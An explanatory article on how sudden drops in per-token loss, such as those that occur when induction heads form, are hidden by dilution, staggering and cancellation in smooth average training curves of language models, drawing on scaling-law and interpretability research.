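# Sudden per-token loss drops hidden inside smooth training curves

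## What is a per-token loss, and what does a training curve average over?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible piece of text is to fill a given place in a passage, usually the place right after the last word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the pieces of text that actually occur get higher probabilities. A training curve plots the model's average prediction error, or loss, against the amount of training. The curve usually drops steeply at first and then flattens out, with few visible kinks. But each point averages thousands or millions of predictions, and the loss on a single prediction can barely change for most of a run and then fall within a short part of it. Researchers who study how models work are interested in these drops because, in the best-studied cases, they coincide with the formation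 of a new mechanism inside the network.

### From a probability to a loss

Before a model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which all come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, a rarer word such as an unusual name may be split into several, and punctuation marks are also tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

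Most language models learn by predicting the next token. At each position in a passage, the model uses only the preceding tokens to assign every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. A passage of 1,024 tokens therefore supplies about 1,024 predictions to score.

Masked prediction instead trains a model to recover the tokens at selected positions from the text on both sides. In the paper that introduced Google's BERT model, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the positions in each passage at random. They replaced the token with a special mask symbol at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. Only the chosen positions count towards the loss, so a passage of 512 tokens yields about 77 predictions.

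The scoring rule is the same for both tasks. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that really stands at a position, the per-token loss there is

ℓ = −ln *p*

The per-token loss is the simplest form of cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with the true probabilities of all possible tokens. The true probabilities are unknown, so in practice the token that occurred is treated as certain, which leaves only the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, 0.01 gives 4.61, and a uniform guess over 50,257 tokens gives 10.8.

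Because the loss is logarithmic, a drop of 1 nat means the correct token's probability has grown by a factor of about 2.7, whatever its starting value. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3 nats, and so does raising it from 0.1 to 1. A per-token loss can therefore fall a long way while the model's top guess is still wrong nearly every time, which is one reason to distinguish loss from accuracy.

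### What goes into the average

At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text and the training program updates the weights once. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of public models that many studies of training rely on. A full training run for these models takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each (1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens), or 300 billion tokens in total. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights: the untrained weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps.

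The cheapest curve to draw plots the loss on whatever batch the model has just processed. That batch changes at every step, so it is no use for following a single prediction. For that, researchers need a validation set, a fixed body of text that they keep out of training and score again at each checkpoint. Every token in it then has a loss curve of its own, and the average loss at checkpoint *t* is

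L(*t*) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(*t*)

where the sum runs over all N scored tokens in the set. (For a masked model, those are the masked positions.)

The index *i* stands for one token at one position in one text, not for an entry in the vocabulary. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "contextualized token instances". Each occurrence of the word "bank" therefore has its own loss curve, and the curve for "bank" as the fortieth token of one news article may look nothing like the curve for "bank" in the next.

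Suppose each word and punctuation mark in the invented sentence "Dr Ito arrived, then Dr Ito phoned Dr Lee." is one token. The first "Dr" isn't scored because nothing comes before it, which leaves ten scored tokens. Suppose also that, between an early and a late checkpoint, the model becomes more likely to follow "Dr" with whatever token came after the previous "Dr".

| Token | Probability, early | Probability, late | Loss, early | Loss, late | Change |
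|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ito", first time | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 6.21 | 6.07 | −0.14 |
| "Ito", second time | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 0.51 | −3.40 |
| "Lee" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.91 | 6.91 | +3.00 |
| Other seven tokens, total | | | 22.80 | 22.80 | 0.00 |
| Average over all ten | | | 3.68 | 3.63 | −0.05 |

The second "Ito" is now thirty times as probable, while "Lee" is twenty times less probable because the model now puts most of the probability at that position on a third "Ito". The probability of the first "Ito" has hardly changed, although it is the same vocabulary entry as the second. The average loss has fallen by 0.05 nats, which is too little to notice on a training curve.

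This also happens in real text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the loss on each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. In one short window of training, the model became much better at predicting the end of a repeated "The Dursleys". It also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

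Averaging hides sudden per-token drops mostly because it divides the total loss by the number of tokens, and partly because increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. If a model learns an ability that affects one token in ten thousand, and the loss on each of those tokens suddenly falls by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.0003 nats. Drops that happen at different times for different tokens are even harder to see, because their sum can be smooth even when each drop is sudden.

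### Why the average looks so regular

The average is very useful because it is smooth. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on unseen text falls roughly as a power of the number of weights, the amount of training data, or the computation used, as long as the other factors are not limiting it. This relationship is called a scaling law, and it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent for model size is small, about 0.076, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

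After an initial unsettled period, Kaplan and colleagues modeled the loss as a floor set by the model's size plus a part that shrinks roughly as (2,100/*S*) to the power 0.76, where *S* is the number of training steps, counted as if the batches were very large. The second part is 1 nat at 2,100 steps, 0.17 nats at 21,000 and 0.03 nats at 210,000. Under this formula, the average loss falls by about 0.07 nats between steps 21,000 and 42,000, more than 200 times the 0.0003 nats of the rare ability above. An analyst would have to know that the ability was there, and on which tokens, to have any chance of finding it.

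Developers use these curves to forecast the final loss of a long run and to decide how to divide computation between model size and data. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that the shape of the curve also depends on the training schedule, which sets how far each update moves the weights and how large the batches are at each stage. A bend in the average can therefore come from a changed setting, without the model gaining a new ability.

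### What "sudden" means, and what can jump

Informally, a drop is sudden if most of it happens in a short part of training, with flatter stretches on either side. Wang and colleagues describe the typical case as a high plateau, where the model cannot yet predict the token reliably, followed by a rapid fall to a lower plateau. What counts as short depends on the length of the run, and a formal test also needs rules for handling noise and drawing the time axis.

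How sudden a drop looks also depends on how often the weights were saved. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small Pythia models a sequence that counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and tracked the probability of "9" as the next token. The probability stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the total, so they can't show whether the jump took all 1,000 steps or only ten.

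In that experiment, the probability of one token jumped, and the token's loss is the same quantity on another scale. Researchers also report jumps in two other quantities, often under the same names ("breakthrough", "emergence", "phase transition"), and conflating the three causes a good deal of confusion.

A benchmark score, the share of test questions that a model gets right, can jump when no per-token loss does. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explain why in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If an answer counts only when all of its *k* tokens are correct, and each is correct with probability *p* independently of the others, the score is about *p* to the power *k*. For ten-token answers, if *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the per-token loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11 nats, while the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. On a graph, the ability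 seems to appear suddenly, even though the losses fell at a fairly even pace.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same algebra applies to checkpoints of one run. They found that over 92% of the abilities that earlier annotators had marked as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under only two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

The scoring rule is the first thing to check when a score jumps, but it does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the check on checkpoints, using two exam-style benchmarks and continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve once the average training loss had fallen below a certain level.

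The remaining quantity measures a structure inside the network, usually an attention head. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the standard design for language models. At each position in a text, a head gives weights to other positions and carries over information from those with the largest weights. A trained model has dozens to thousands of heads, and some specialise, for instance in the token just before the current one or in a verb's object. Researchers can measure a head's attention pattern at every checkpoint without looking at the loss. In the counting experiment, Baherwani and colleagues found heads whose attention went from roughly even to sharply focused over the same interval in which the probability of "9" jumped.

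The timing does not always match this closely. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked the average loss, an attention pattern and a grammar benchmark separately in BERT models, and the attention pattern jumped before the benchmark did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt. Evidence of a jump in a loss, a score or a structure therefore does not by itself show that the others jumped too.

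### The question

It is still unclear how much the average conceals. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training and mostly go unseen because the usual metric collapses everything into a single number. Barez and colleagues call the average loss the "crudest instrument" for finding transitions, and warn that a curve without a bump is no evidence that nothing happened. Yet the two most famous sudden changes, one in next-token models and one in masked models, both left a visible mark on the average curve. They became famous partly for that reason, so they may not tell us much about changes that leave no mark. Researchers also disagree about how a typical token's loss falls. Some find that it falls mainly in one step, others that it falls gradually or in several stages.

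The average loss is the right measure for choosing a model's size or the length of a training run, and the sudden drops it hides do little harm for that purpose. It is a much poorer guide to when a particular ability will appear, including abilities that developers would want to know about in advance.

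## How do many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve?

A sudden drop may not show in the average loss because it affects few tokens (dilution), because other drops happen at other times (staggering), or because the loss on other tokens rises at the same moment (cancellation). Dilution and staggering usually work together, so that thousands of tiny drops at different times add up to a large fall with no visible step.

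Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for 0.1% of tokens and lowers the loss on each of them by 2 nats, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The average loss falls by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats. If there are 1,000 such skills, each of which matters for a different 0.1% of tokens, together they lower the average by 2 nats. The shape of the curve depends on when the model learns each one. If it learned all of them within the same 1,000 steps, the curve would drop steeply.

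If the learning times are instead spread evenly over 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia run, a new drop begins every 143 steps. If each drop takes 1,000 steps, about seven are under way at any moment, and the average loss falls in a nearly straight line, by 0.014 nats per 1,000 steps. Each token's loss still stays flat for more than 99% of the run and falls by 2 nats during its drop.

Real learning times would not be so evenly spaced. If they were random, the number of drops under way would typically range from about four to ten, so the slope of the curve would vary by more than a third. The curve would still have no visible step, so researchers looking for hidden changes often examine the slope as well as the loss.

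### Cancellation

To measure cancellation, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, split the change between two checkpoints into two factors. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss of token *i*, then

M = (1/N) Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

|ΔL| = M × (1 − D)

M is the typical size of a token's change, ignoring direction. D is the share of the movement that cancels out. It is 0 if every token moves the same way and 1 if the rises exactly offset the falls. In the invented sentence about Dr Ito, three tokens changed by −0.14, −3.40 and +3.00 nats. If the other seven did not move, the movements add up to 6.54 nats and the net change is a fall of 0.54, so D is 0.92.

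Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and compared checkpoints at step *t* and step 2*t*. On logarithmic axes, each model's average loss fell along a fairly straight line, then bent onto a much flatter one around step 5,000 or 6,000. The public OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, show the same bend. During this "loss deceleration", M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which on its own would slow the fall in average loss by a factor of 1.5. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which on its own would slow it by a factor of 10. After the bend, each doubling of training length still changed a typical token's loss by about half a nat, but changed the average by only about 0.025 nats.

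Their explanation for the bend involves gradients. A token's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that token's loss fastest, so training moves the weights roughly against the average gradient of a whole batch. Early on, the same changes lower the loss on many tokens. Later, the tokens' gradients increasingly oppose one another, so an update that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. As evidence, they found that after the bend, an update's effect on each token matched the prediction from that token's gradient almost exactly.

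But D overstates how much the model trades one ability for another. A token whose loss bounces between checkpoints also adds to D, although the model has neither gained nor lost anything lasting. This noise probably matters a lot, since D was higher when the checkpoints were closer together. When D was measured after single updates, using text outside the training batch, it approached 1 well before the bend. D also compares only two moments, so it doesn't show whether a change was sudden or gradual.

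Because of cancellation, models with the same average loss can still differ. Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same average loss from two OLMo models of different sizes. On several benchmarks, the smaller model's checkpoints from after its bend usually outscored the larger model's checkpoints from before or during its bend.

### From learning times to a loss curve

Staggering has a simple mathematical form. Let τᵢ be the learning time of token *i*, and let g(*u*) be the rate at which a token's loss falls *u* steps after its learning time (or before it, if *u* is negative). The total area under g is the size of the drop, Δ. If all tokens share roughly the same g, the average loss falls at the rate

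−dL/dt = (1/N) Σ g(*t* − τᵢ) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(*t* − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the density of learning times, meaning the share of tokens whose learning times fall in a short interval around τ, divided by the length of that interval. The integral is the convolution of p and g, written p\*g. It amounts to a moving average: to get the slope of the loss curve, take the density of learning times and blur it by the width of one drop.

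If p hardly changes over the width of a drop, the blurring makes no difference and the slope is Δ × p(*t*). The average then shows how many tokens the model is learning at step *t*, but almost nothing about how abruptly it learns each one. Drops that take 100 steps would produce practically the same curve as drops that take 1,000. A smooth average is therefore not evidence for or against sudden drops.

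A power law follows if the density of learning times has a long tail. Suppose p(τ) = Cτ^−(1+β) for some constants C and β. The excess loss at step *t*, meaning the loss that further training could still remove, comes from tokens whose learning times lie ahead:

L(*t*) − L(∞) ≈ Δ ∫ₜ^∞ Cτ^−(1+β) dτ = (ΔC/β) *t*^−β

With β = 0.5, every doubling of training time removes 29% of the remaining excess. The approximation is good as long as drops are much shorter than the time already elapsed. For drops with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, the error in the slope at step 10,000 is about 2%.

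The result also holds if later drops take longer. If a drop's duration is proportional to the step at which it happens, a token the model learns at step 50,000 takes five times as long to improve as one it learns at step 10,000. All the drops then have the same width on a logarithmic time axis. This changes the constant in front of *t*^−β but not the exponent.

Wang and colleagues tested the convolution on an artificial task where they could choose the mix of difficulties. They trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, and scored only the answer token. Expressions came in ten lengths, and the model learned the short ones first. When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell nearly in a straight line rather than as a power law. It fell fastest when the model was learning the most answers, and a single shared g combined with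 the measured learning times reproduced its slope almost exactly. The task is unusually clean because each expression has one correct answer and the loss can reach zero, so this result doesn't show whether learning times measured in ordinary text would work equally well.

### When a bump survives

A group of tokens can produce a visible drop in the average loss if many of them drop within the number of steps that a single drop takes. If these tokens make up a fraction *f* of the text and the loss on each falls by Δ nats over *w* steps, they steepen the average curve by *f*Δ/*w* nats per step. The drop is visible only if this is large compared with the slope from everything else the model is learning, and if the total change *f*Δ exceeds the noise between checkpoints.

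In the example of 1,000 skills, the average loss falls by 0.014 nats per 1,000 steps, and each skill learned contributes 0.002 nats. If 50 of the skills arrived in the same 1,000 steps, they would remove 0.1 nats, and the curve would briefly fall at about eight times its usual rate. A single skill that mattered for 5% of tokens would produce an identical bump. A bump is therefore good evidence that many tokens improved together, but it doesn't show whether one skill or 50 caused the improvement. Induction heads are a plausible source of a bump because they help wherever a text repeats itself, which happens often.

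How visible a drop is also depends on how steeply the average loss is falling. Early in training, the average falls steeply enough to hide the drop from learning even a fairly common skill. Late in training, the average is nearly flat, but the skills left to learn are likely to be rare.

### The quantization model

The convolution turns a distribution of learning times into a loss curve, but doesn't explain why the distribution should have a long tail. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the tail to how often different skills are useful. The name "quantization" comes from physics, where energy comes in discrete packets, and not from the engineering practice of storing weights with fewer digits.

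The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction breaks down into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

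To derive the loss, number the quanta from the most to the least frequently useful, and let quantum *k* matter for a fraction p_k of predictions, where p_k is proportional to *k*^−(α+1). Assume that each prediction depends on only one quantum, and that its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

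L_n = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum over the quanta still to be learned is approximately the integral of *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is proportional to *n*^−α. The excess loss is therefore also proportional to *n*^−α. Each new quantum lowers the loss in a discrete step, but there are many steps and they get smaller as *n* grows.

Getting from the number of quanta to training steps takes one more assumption. A quantum that is useful half as often gives the network half as much to learn from, so suppose it takes twice as long to learn. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum *k* then takes about T*k*^(α+1), and after S steps the network has learned

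*n* ≈ (S/T)^(1/(α+1))

quanta. Substituting this into *n*^−α gives an excess loss proportional to S^−α/(α+1). This is the long-tailed case of the convolution with β = α/(α+1). Later quanta are further apart in time and each matters for fewer tokens, and together these two effects produce the tail.

The same reasoning gives an exponent for model size. If every quantum needs the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the total number of weights, so the excess loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent α. This assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for all quanta, but Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which the loss before learning is higher for rarer quanta. The result was still close to a power law, with a logarithmic correction.

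Hypothesis 1 is the riskiest, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. It may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process than to suppose that every gradual improvement is the sum of many small discrete ones. The assumption that each prediction depends on one quantum is also doubtful for real text, where many tokens appear to depend on several skills.

### A test with 500 subtasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data they built to satisfy its hypotheses. In their task, multitask sparse parity, each input has 100 random task bits and 500 control bits, with exactly one control bit switched on. Each control bit stands for a different subtask, which is to find the parity of three particular task bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). The network has to learn which three from examples.

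Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. A batch of 20,000 examples contained roughly 6,900 from the most common subtask and about one from the rarest. The network had a single hidden layer and trained for 200,000 steps.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat, dropped fairly rapidly, and then levelled off near zero. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more common subtasks, and the mean loss over all subtasks followed a smooth power law. Dilution alone would hide most of the individual drops. The hundredth most common subtask makes up about 0.05% of the data, so when its loss falls from 0.69 nats (equivalent to guessing a coin toss) to zero, the mean falls by less than 0.0004 nats.

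The experiment proves that a smooth power law can consist of sudden drops. It can't show that the loss curves of language models do, partly because parity tends to be learned suddenly. A network that has identified only two of the three relevant bits can still do no better than guess, whereas partly understanding a sentence usually makes the next word a little easier to predict.

Even on this favourable data, the predicted exponent was too low. With α = 0.4, the theory gives 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, because learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. Much of the remaining gap may come from the limited number of subtasks. The theory assumes an endless supply of ever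 rarer quanta, but a network that has learned most of the 500 subtasks soon has nothing left to learn, so its loss falls faster than the formula predicts.

The match is also loose for real language models. Across six Pythia models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size. If α is 0.083, the exponent for training steps should be about 0.077, but they measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

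Michaud and colleagues also tried to test the third hypothesis directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well, grouped those with similar gradients, and treated each group as a rough stand-in for one quantum. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they ran the same method on the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The language result is compatible with the hypothesis, but the method is too imprecise to rule out quite a few others.

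### Why a network might learn a skill suddenly

The quantization model assumes that each skill arrives suddenly. For some very simple networks, mathematicians can derive this from the training process itself.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied linear networks with two layers of weights. In their running example, the network learns which properties belong to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The data contain a few independent patterns, called modes. A strong mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers.

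The network's command of a mode is a product, *a*, of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. If the mode has strength *s*, and training starts from small weights and minimises squared error, then

d*a*/dt = (2/*c*) × *a* × (*s* − *a*)

where *c* is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the amount of data. The factor *a* is there because each layer's update is proportional to the weight in the other layer. While both weights are tiny, neither can grow quickly. As one grows it speeds up the other, and the factor (*s* − *a*) finally brings the growth to a halt. The result is an S-shaped curve that is halfway up after roughly (*c*/2*s*) × ln(*s*/ε) steps, where ε is the starting value of *a*, and almost complete after twice that time. Strong modes therefore come first and weak ones later.

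A one-layer network can represent the same solutions, but each mode follows *s*(1 − e^(−t/*c*)), which is steepest at the start, and all modes take about the same time to learn. In this setting, both the plateau and the staggered timing come from having more than one layer.

The two-layer network also makes some temporary errors. After it learns to separate animals from plants, but before it can separate birds from fish, it predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly. Saxe and colleagues proved that the one-layer network never makes this kind of error. The two-layer network's error is a small, fully understood example of cancellation, in which a new distinction improves predictions overall but makes a few of them worse until the network learns a finer distinction that corrects them.

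Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied the same mathematics to multitask sparse parity. In their model, the strength R_k of skill *k* grows towards its final value S as

R_k(*t*)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2ηp_kS*t*))

where η is the learning rate and p_k is again the frequency of the skill. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long. Michaud and colleagues had to assume this relationship, while here it follows from the equations, and so does the exponent α/(α+1).

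The model also made correct predictions about networks it doesn't describe exactly. Nam and colleagues adjusted one constant to fit an ordinary two-layer network learning a single parity skill. With no further adjustment, the model predicted roughly when such a network would acquire each of five skills. In a small transformer, each skill's emergence time increased with its rank in the way the model predicts.

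The equation limits how sudden these transitions can be. If a skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, the wait before the transition is less than twice as long as the transition itself, measured as the rise from 5% to 95% of final strength. For the wait to be ten times as long, the skill would have to start at about 10⁻²⁷ of its final strength. Layered weights therefore explain why a plateau comes before a rise, but they don't readily explain a loss drop that takes less than 1% of a run.

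Transitions this wide soon overlap. With the same starting strength and α = 0.6, each of the first three transitions ends before the next begins, but the fifth begins before the fourth ends. The overlap grows with every later skill because the transitions lengthen faster than the gaps between them, so the average loss becomes smoother as training goes on. It still follows the power law because each transition lengthens in proportion to its learning time.

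Drops in real networks are more gradual than the model predicts. Nam and colleagues found that their two-layer networks began to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer to finish, because several neurons contribute to each skill and the slow ones leave a long tail. Both solvable models also use squared error instead of loss in nats, and both treat skills as independent, which is unlikely to hold in language. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy, in which a network needs some before it can learn others. After learning a prerequisite that many skills share, a network could then learn all of those skills at nearly the same time, producing a bump that no model of independent skills would predict.

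## Which tokens improve suddenly when induction heads form?

Most of the tokens that improve repeat something from earlier in the same text. If "Ito" has already followed "Dr" once, a model with induction heads gives "Ito" a much higher probability the next time "Dr" appears. Language models acquire this ability within a short window early in training. Ordinary text contains so many repeats that the drops together bend the average loss curve.

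### The two-head circuit

In a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], where A and B are any two tokens, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues describe how another attention head in an earlier layer helps it do this.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text. The vector starts out encoding little more than the token at that position, and each layer adds information to it. To choose where to attend, a head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at each position it can attend to. It gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. The circuit then works as follows:

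1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query for A. Its keys come from the "token before" part of each vector, so the best match is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into the vector at the second A, which makes B more probable as the next token.

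The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even for a name that never occurred in the training data.

The circuit needs two layers because a head's attention from one position to another depends only on the vectors at those two positions. In the first layer, the vector at B contains no information about the A before it, so a head at the second A cannot single out B. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can.

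Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this account in two-layer models and published the results alongside the original paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss remained. For the previous-token head, the rule preserved 99% of the effect. For the induction head, matching a single preceding token preserved about 65%, and also matching two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple circuit therefore explains most of what these heads do, but real induction heads do somewhat more.

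In larger models the circuit is hard to read from the weights, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that it can't rely on memorised phrases, and measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. This is the head's prefix-matching score. An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

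### A short window early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Some were small models with one to six layers, which they saved 200 times each, and the largest had 13 billion weights. To measure how much a model gains from a longer context, they compared its loss at two places in the same texts:

in-context learning score = (average loss on the 50th token) − (average loss on the 500th token)

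(They subtract in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) The score was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens, it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. For the large models, this rise took perhaps 1–2% of the run. In the small models, the transition came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

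Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window, except in the ordinary one-layer models, which never formed induction heads and whose in-context learning score never rose much. Finer measurements can divide the transition further, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) places the circuit's formation across two successive stages.

The final score was about 0.4 nats for models of every size, from two layers to 13 billion weights. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens of a text. Because that lead lowers the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens about equally, it cancels out of the score. A flat score after the window therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped improving, or even that it still uses context in the same way.

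### The evidence from single tokens

In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, Olsson and colleagues found that most of the changes during the window when induction heads form were at repeated tokens. The model got better at predicting "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Both changes happened because the circuit copies whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, whether or not the text is about to repeat itself.

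Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that one paragraph is only an anecdote. For a broader test, they picked one random token from each of 10,000 texts and used the same tokens for every model. For each saved copy of a model, the losses on these tokens form a list of 10,000 numbers, called the per-token loss vector, which contains far more information than the average loss.

Principal component analysis reduces vectors of 10,000 numbers to two dimensions so that they can be plotted. It treats each vector as a point, finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and plots each point by its position along those two directions. Olsson and colleagues did this jointly for 200 checkpoints of each of 12 small models, and separately for the larger ones. Each model's points trace a path over training, and this path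 turned sharply during the window in models with more than one layer, but not in the one-layer models.

A turn in the path means that the proportions in which different tokens' losses are changing have shifted. If every token had kept improving in the same proportions, the path would have stayed straight, regardless of how fast the model moved along it. The plot can't show which tokens caused the turn, and it omits any change outside the two main directions.

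To connect the change to particular heads, Olsson and colleagues compared two more vectors. One is the change in the 10,000 losses over the window, scaled to length 1:

v = (ℓ_end − ℓ_start) / |ℓ_end − ℓ_start|

The other is the change in the same losses when they remove head *h* from the model, an operation called ablation:

a_h = ℓ_without h − ℓ_with h

The dot product of v and a_h multiplies the vectors token by token and adds up the results. It is negative if removing the head tends to raise the losses that fell during the window and lower the losses that rose. It was negative for induction heads, so removing them partly reversed the transition across thousands of unrelated texts. In one six-layer model, though, removing a head that was not an induction head, and that had developed only in the second half of training, had a similar effect.

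### Why the average shows this transition

Average loss curves are normally convex, meaning they flatten as training continues. During the window when induction heads form, the curve became steeper. According to Olsson and colleagues, this was the only non-convex stretch of training. The one-layer models had no such bump, and the loss curves of the deeper small models first separated from the one-layer curve at this point. The best-known sudden change in language models is therefore visible in the average loss, although the average doesn't show which tokens caused it.

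The bump is visible because the circuit affects many tokens at about the same time. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted the tokens in their training data that complete a pair already seen earlier in the same passage. These made up 31.7% of the total. If induction heads lowered the loss on them by just 0.5 nats on average, the average over all tokens would fall by about 0.16 nats. (The 31.7% is an upper limit on the tokens that benefit, since many repeated pairs, such as "of the", are easy to predict without copying.)

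The drops coincide because the same circuit predicts the second token of every repeated pair. The model uses it to predict both "Dursley" after "Mrs" and "Ito" after "Dr" when those pairs appeared earlier in the text, so it learns these tokens at about the same time.

The reason the circuit itself forms abruptly is less certain. For copying, neither a previous-token head nor an induction head is useful without the other, because the induction head reads the previous-token head's output. Saxe and colleagues' two-layer networks have a long plateau for a similar reason. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on an artificial task fell suddenly to nearly zero as the circuit formed.

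Random starting weights may also give some heads a slight tendency to match repeats, which training then strengthens. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a layer containing trained previous-token heads into an untrained copy of the same model, the highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training.

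### Do the heads cause the drops?

Induction heads and better use of context could appear together because something else causes both. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position *j* is a mixture of that position's ordinary key and the one before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

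Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ converts to a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at B can now contain information about A without help from an earlier head. If induction heads drive the transition, it should therefore appear in one-layer models and come earlier in deeper ones, and both happened.

The ablations are the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them on small models, removing one head at a time at checkpoints throughout training. In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of the run. Testing many checkpoints matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the ability arose because the head formed.

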